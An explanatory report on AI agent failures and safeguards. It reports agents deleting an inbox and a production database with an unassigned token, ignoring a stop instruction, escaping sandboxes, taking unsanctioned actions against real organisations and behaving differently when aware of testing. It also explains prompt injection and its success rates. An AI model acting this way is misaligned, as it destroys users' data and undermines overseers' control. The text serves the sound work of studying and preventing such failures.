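Yue told the agent to stop, but it did not, and Yue had to run to the computer it was using. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, says it deleted the whole inbox.

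### A token with too much access

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate testing environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent came across a credential that didn't match, searched for another, and found an API token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send the hosting company, Railway, a single command to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

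Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. Abdelwahab's post-mortem for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had the broadest access available. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a delete command sent by software took effect immediately.

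The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, so on Saturday morning rental companies faced customers whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to software commands too.

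The agent's explanation for deleting the volume is weak evidence of the cause, and the command in the log is much better evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. But the model generated that text afterward, from a prompt that contained the question and presumably the rules and the record of the deletion. The claim by Replit's agent that it had panicked is also weak evidence of the cause.

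### A dispute over who was at fault

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service failed for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

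These accounts are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a person can wrongly give it the power to carry the action out. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but in this case it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo. The label still affects counts of failures, because a case filed under user error may never appear in a list of AI incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them.

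### Why incidents don't give a rate

These cases show that certain kinds of failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody counts the successful runs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if these came from 10 million runs, and about one in 53 million if they came from 10 billion. The count is probably far too low, since a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is less likely to make the news than a deleted database.

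A rate would also need some measure of severity. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of the violations),

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has 1. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation on 1%. Most companies would much rather have the first.

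In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the same group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed to the US standards agency NIST a reporting system for agents like the one in US aviation, where people can report incidents anonymously in a standard format. Such reports would help engineers understand what causes incidents, but calculating incident rates would also require companies to disclose how many runs their agents had made.

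### Instructions hidden in observations

These five failures involved no attacker, but outsiders can also influence an agent through the loop. The harness adds observations to the same prompt that holds the user's instructions, and the model processes both as tokens. Developers can label the source of each piece of text and train the model to prioritise the user's instructions, but this is a learned tendency that the model may not always follow. If an agent opens an email to summarise it, and the email says to forward other messages, the agent may forward them. This is called prompt injection. It matters more for agents than for plain chatbots because an agent can act on the injected instruction.

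Attacks succeed much less often than they did. The Decoder reports that none worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers had 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

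Like pass@k, these figures measure the chance of at least one success in several attempts, and an attacker needs only one. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts would imply about 0.13% per attempt and 13% within 100. The real figure for 100 attempts may be lower, since some scenarios probably resist every attempt. Even if the 129 scenarios with zero successes were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, and real attackers reuse whatever works rather than choosing at random.

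Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model, tested without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so companies should still plan for occasional successful attacks.

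### Agents that exceed their authority

The PocketOS agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Anthropic tests its models for a related behaviour, escaping from a sandbox (an enclosed test environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to do this in controlled tests, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

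A model can also exceed its authority during a test and affect real people. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with deliberate internet access and Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. Few ordinary users would recreate these conditions, so the figure is weak evidence about office work. In another incident that year, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Scientific American reported.

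A failure rate can change greatly depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, or one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. To estimate how often a model takes such an opportunity, Anthropic would have to count only the runs that offered one.

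### Permissions, undo and spending limits

Ordinary safeguards act on the loop at different points:

| Safeguard | Change to the loop |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | the harness or the outside service refuses some tool calls |
| Reversible actions | the call runs, but a person can undo it for a time |
| Spending limit | payments fail once the total reaches a cap |
| Approval | the loop pauses until a person accepts or rejects the call |
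| Stopping when unsure | the model asks a question or ends the run instead of acting |

The evidence for narrow permissions comes mostly from asking how they would have changed past incidents, since nobody has run a controlled trial. These counterfactuals are fairly convincing. If the PocketOS token had worked only in staging, Railway would have refused the command. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to her inbox would have been enough, and it would have prevented the agent from deleting emails even after it lost her instruction. Narrow permissions also limit what an attacker can achieve through prompt injection, because the agent can carry out an injected instruction only with the tools and access it already has.

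This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit. Crane, in the project rules, and Cursor, in its own instructions, had both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but it deleted the volume anyway. The main drawback of narrow permissions is inconvenience. An agent that lacks access to something it needs will fail or interrupt its user, and a user who is tired of interruptions may give it a broader token.

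The evidence is better for making actions reversible, since similar mistakes have led to very different losses. In November 2026 a Claude agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but the professor recovered them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. By contrast, an agent's deletion of a television show's edit apparently erased months of work and left the show unable to air, according to the same site's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

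A backup helps only if the agent can't delete it along with the original and the user notices the problem in time. Forty-eight hours is enough time to notice a missing database, but a few changed prices may go unnoticed for weeks. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In the PocketOS case, Railway eventually restored the data, but the rental companies spent a weekend without it.

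A spending limit can block a purchase even when confirmation fails. A $20 cap per payment on Fowler's card, for example, would have blocked the $31.43 order. A cap on each payment isn't enough, because an agent stuck in a loop could make 100 payments of $19 and spend $1,900. A daily cap limits each day's loss however often the agent repeats its mistake. Many harnesses already cap what a run may spend on calls to the model, but that doesn't limit what the agent buys. Spending limits also don't protect things an agent can damage without spending money, such as Yue's email.

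### Asking a person first

One safeguard is to require a person's approval just before the agent acts, and OpenAI still relies on it. AARP reports that ChatGPT asks before making a purchase or sending an email, and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Operator's egg order shows the weakness of letting the model decide when to ask. A harness can reliably pause before a tool call named "delete", but it may be harder to detect that a click in a browser will place an order. In that case, the shop or bank is better placed to require confirmation.

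The request must also give the person enough information to judge the command. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to indicate that it held production data. A developer who saw that command during a staging task might well have approved it. Requiring the person to type the volume's name, as Crane proposes, would be safer, provided the name shows what the volume contains.

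It is not well established whether people who approve many requests keep reading them. Anthropic's usage data, described earlier, show that experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it act without approving each step. This pattern suggests that people tire of approving or come to trust the agent, but the data don't measure how carefully they read the requests they still receive. In their submission to NIST, Rabanser and colleagues call work shared between people and agents "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

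The workload alone is reason to doubt that a person will review every request carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. Reading each for 20 seconds takes 67 minutes a day and turns up, on average, one harmful request per five-day week. Someone who reads only every tenth request and approves the rest will miss nine tenths of the harmful ones. If the harness requires approval only for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, and these come to six a day, careful reading takes two minutes, but any other harmful action goes ahead without review.

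### Stopping when unsure

An agent that recognised its own uncertainty would need far fewer approvals. OpenAI designed Operator on this principle, and its announcement said that it "simply hands control back to the user" when it gets stuck. But neither Operator nor the PocketOS agent was stuck when it bought the eggs or deleted the volume, since each had an action it could take.

Having an agent hand the tasks it is least sure of to a person is a weak safeguard at present, because most agents' confidence ratings barely separated their successes from their failures in the repeated-run tests. Suppose an agent would fail 10 tasks out of 100 and hands over the 20 it is least sure of. If its ratings are unrelated to whether it succeeds, those 20 will include two of the failures on average. The other eight will be among the 80 tasks it completes alone, so it will still fail 10% of those. If its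 ratings were perfect, all 10 failures would be among the 20 it handed over.

Until models' confidence ratings become more reliable, developers can use specific events to trigger some stops. The harness could end the run when the agent tries a credential that nobody assigned to the task, or when a query on a live database unexpectedly returns nothing. These rules will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but they don't depend on the model detecting its own errors.

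People also need a way to stop the agent from outside. Yue had to run across her home to stop hers. A message telling an agent to stop only adds text to its prompt, which the model may process too late or fail to follow. A control in the harness that blocks all further tool calls works regardless of the model's next reply.
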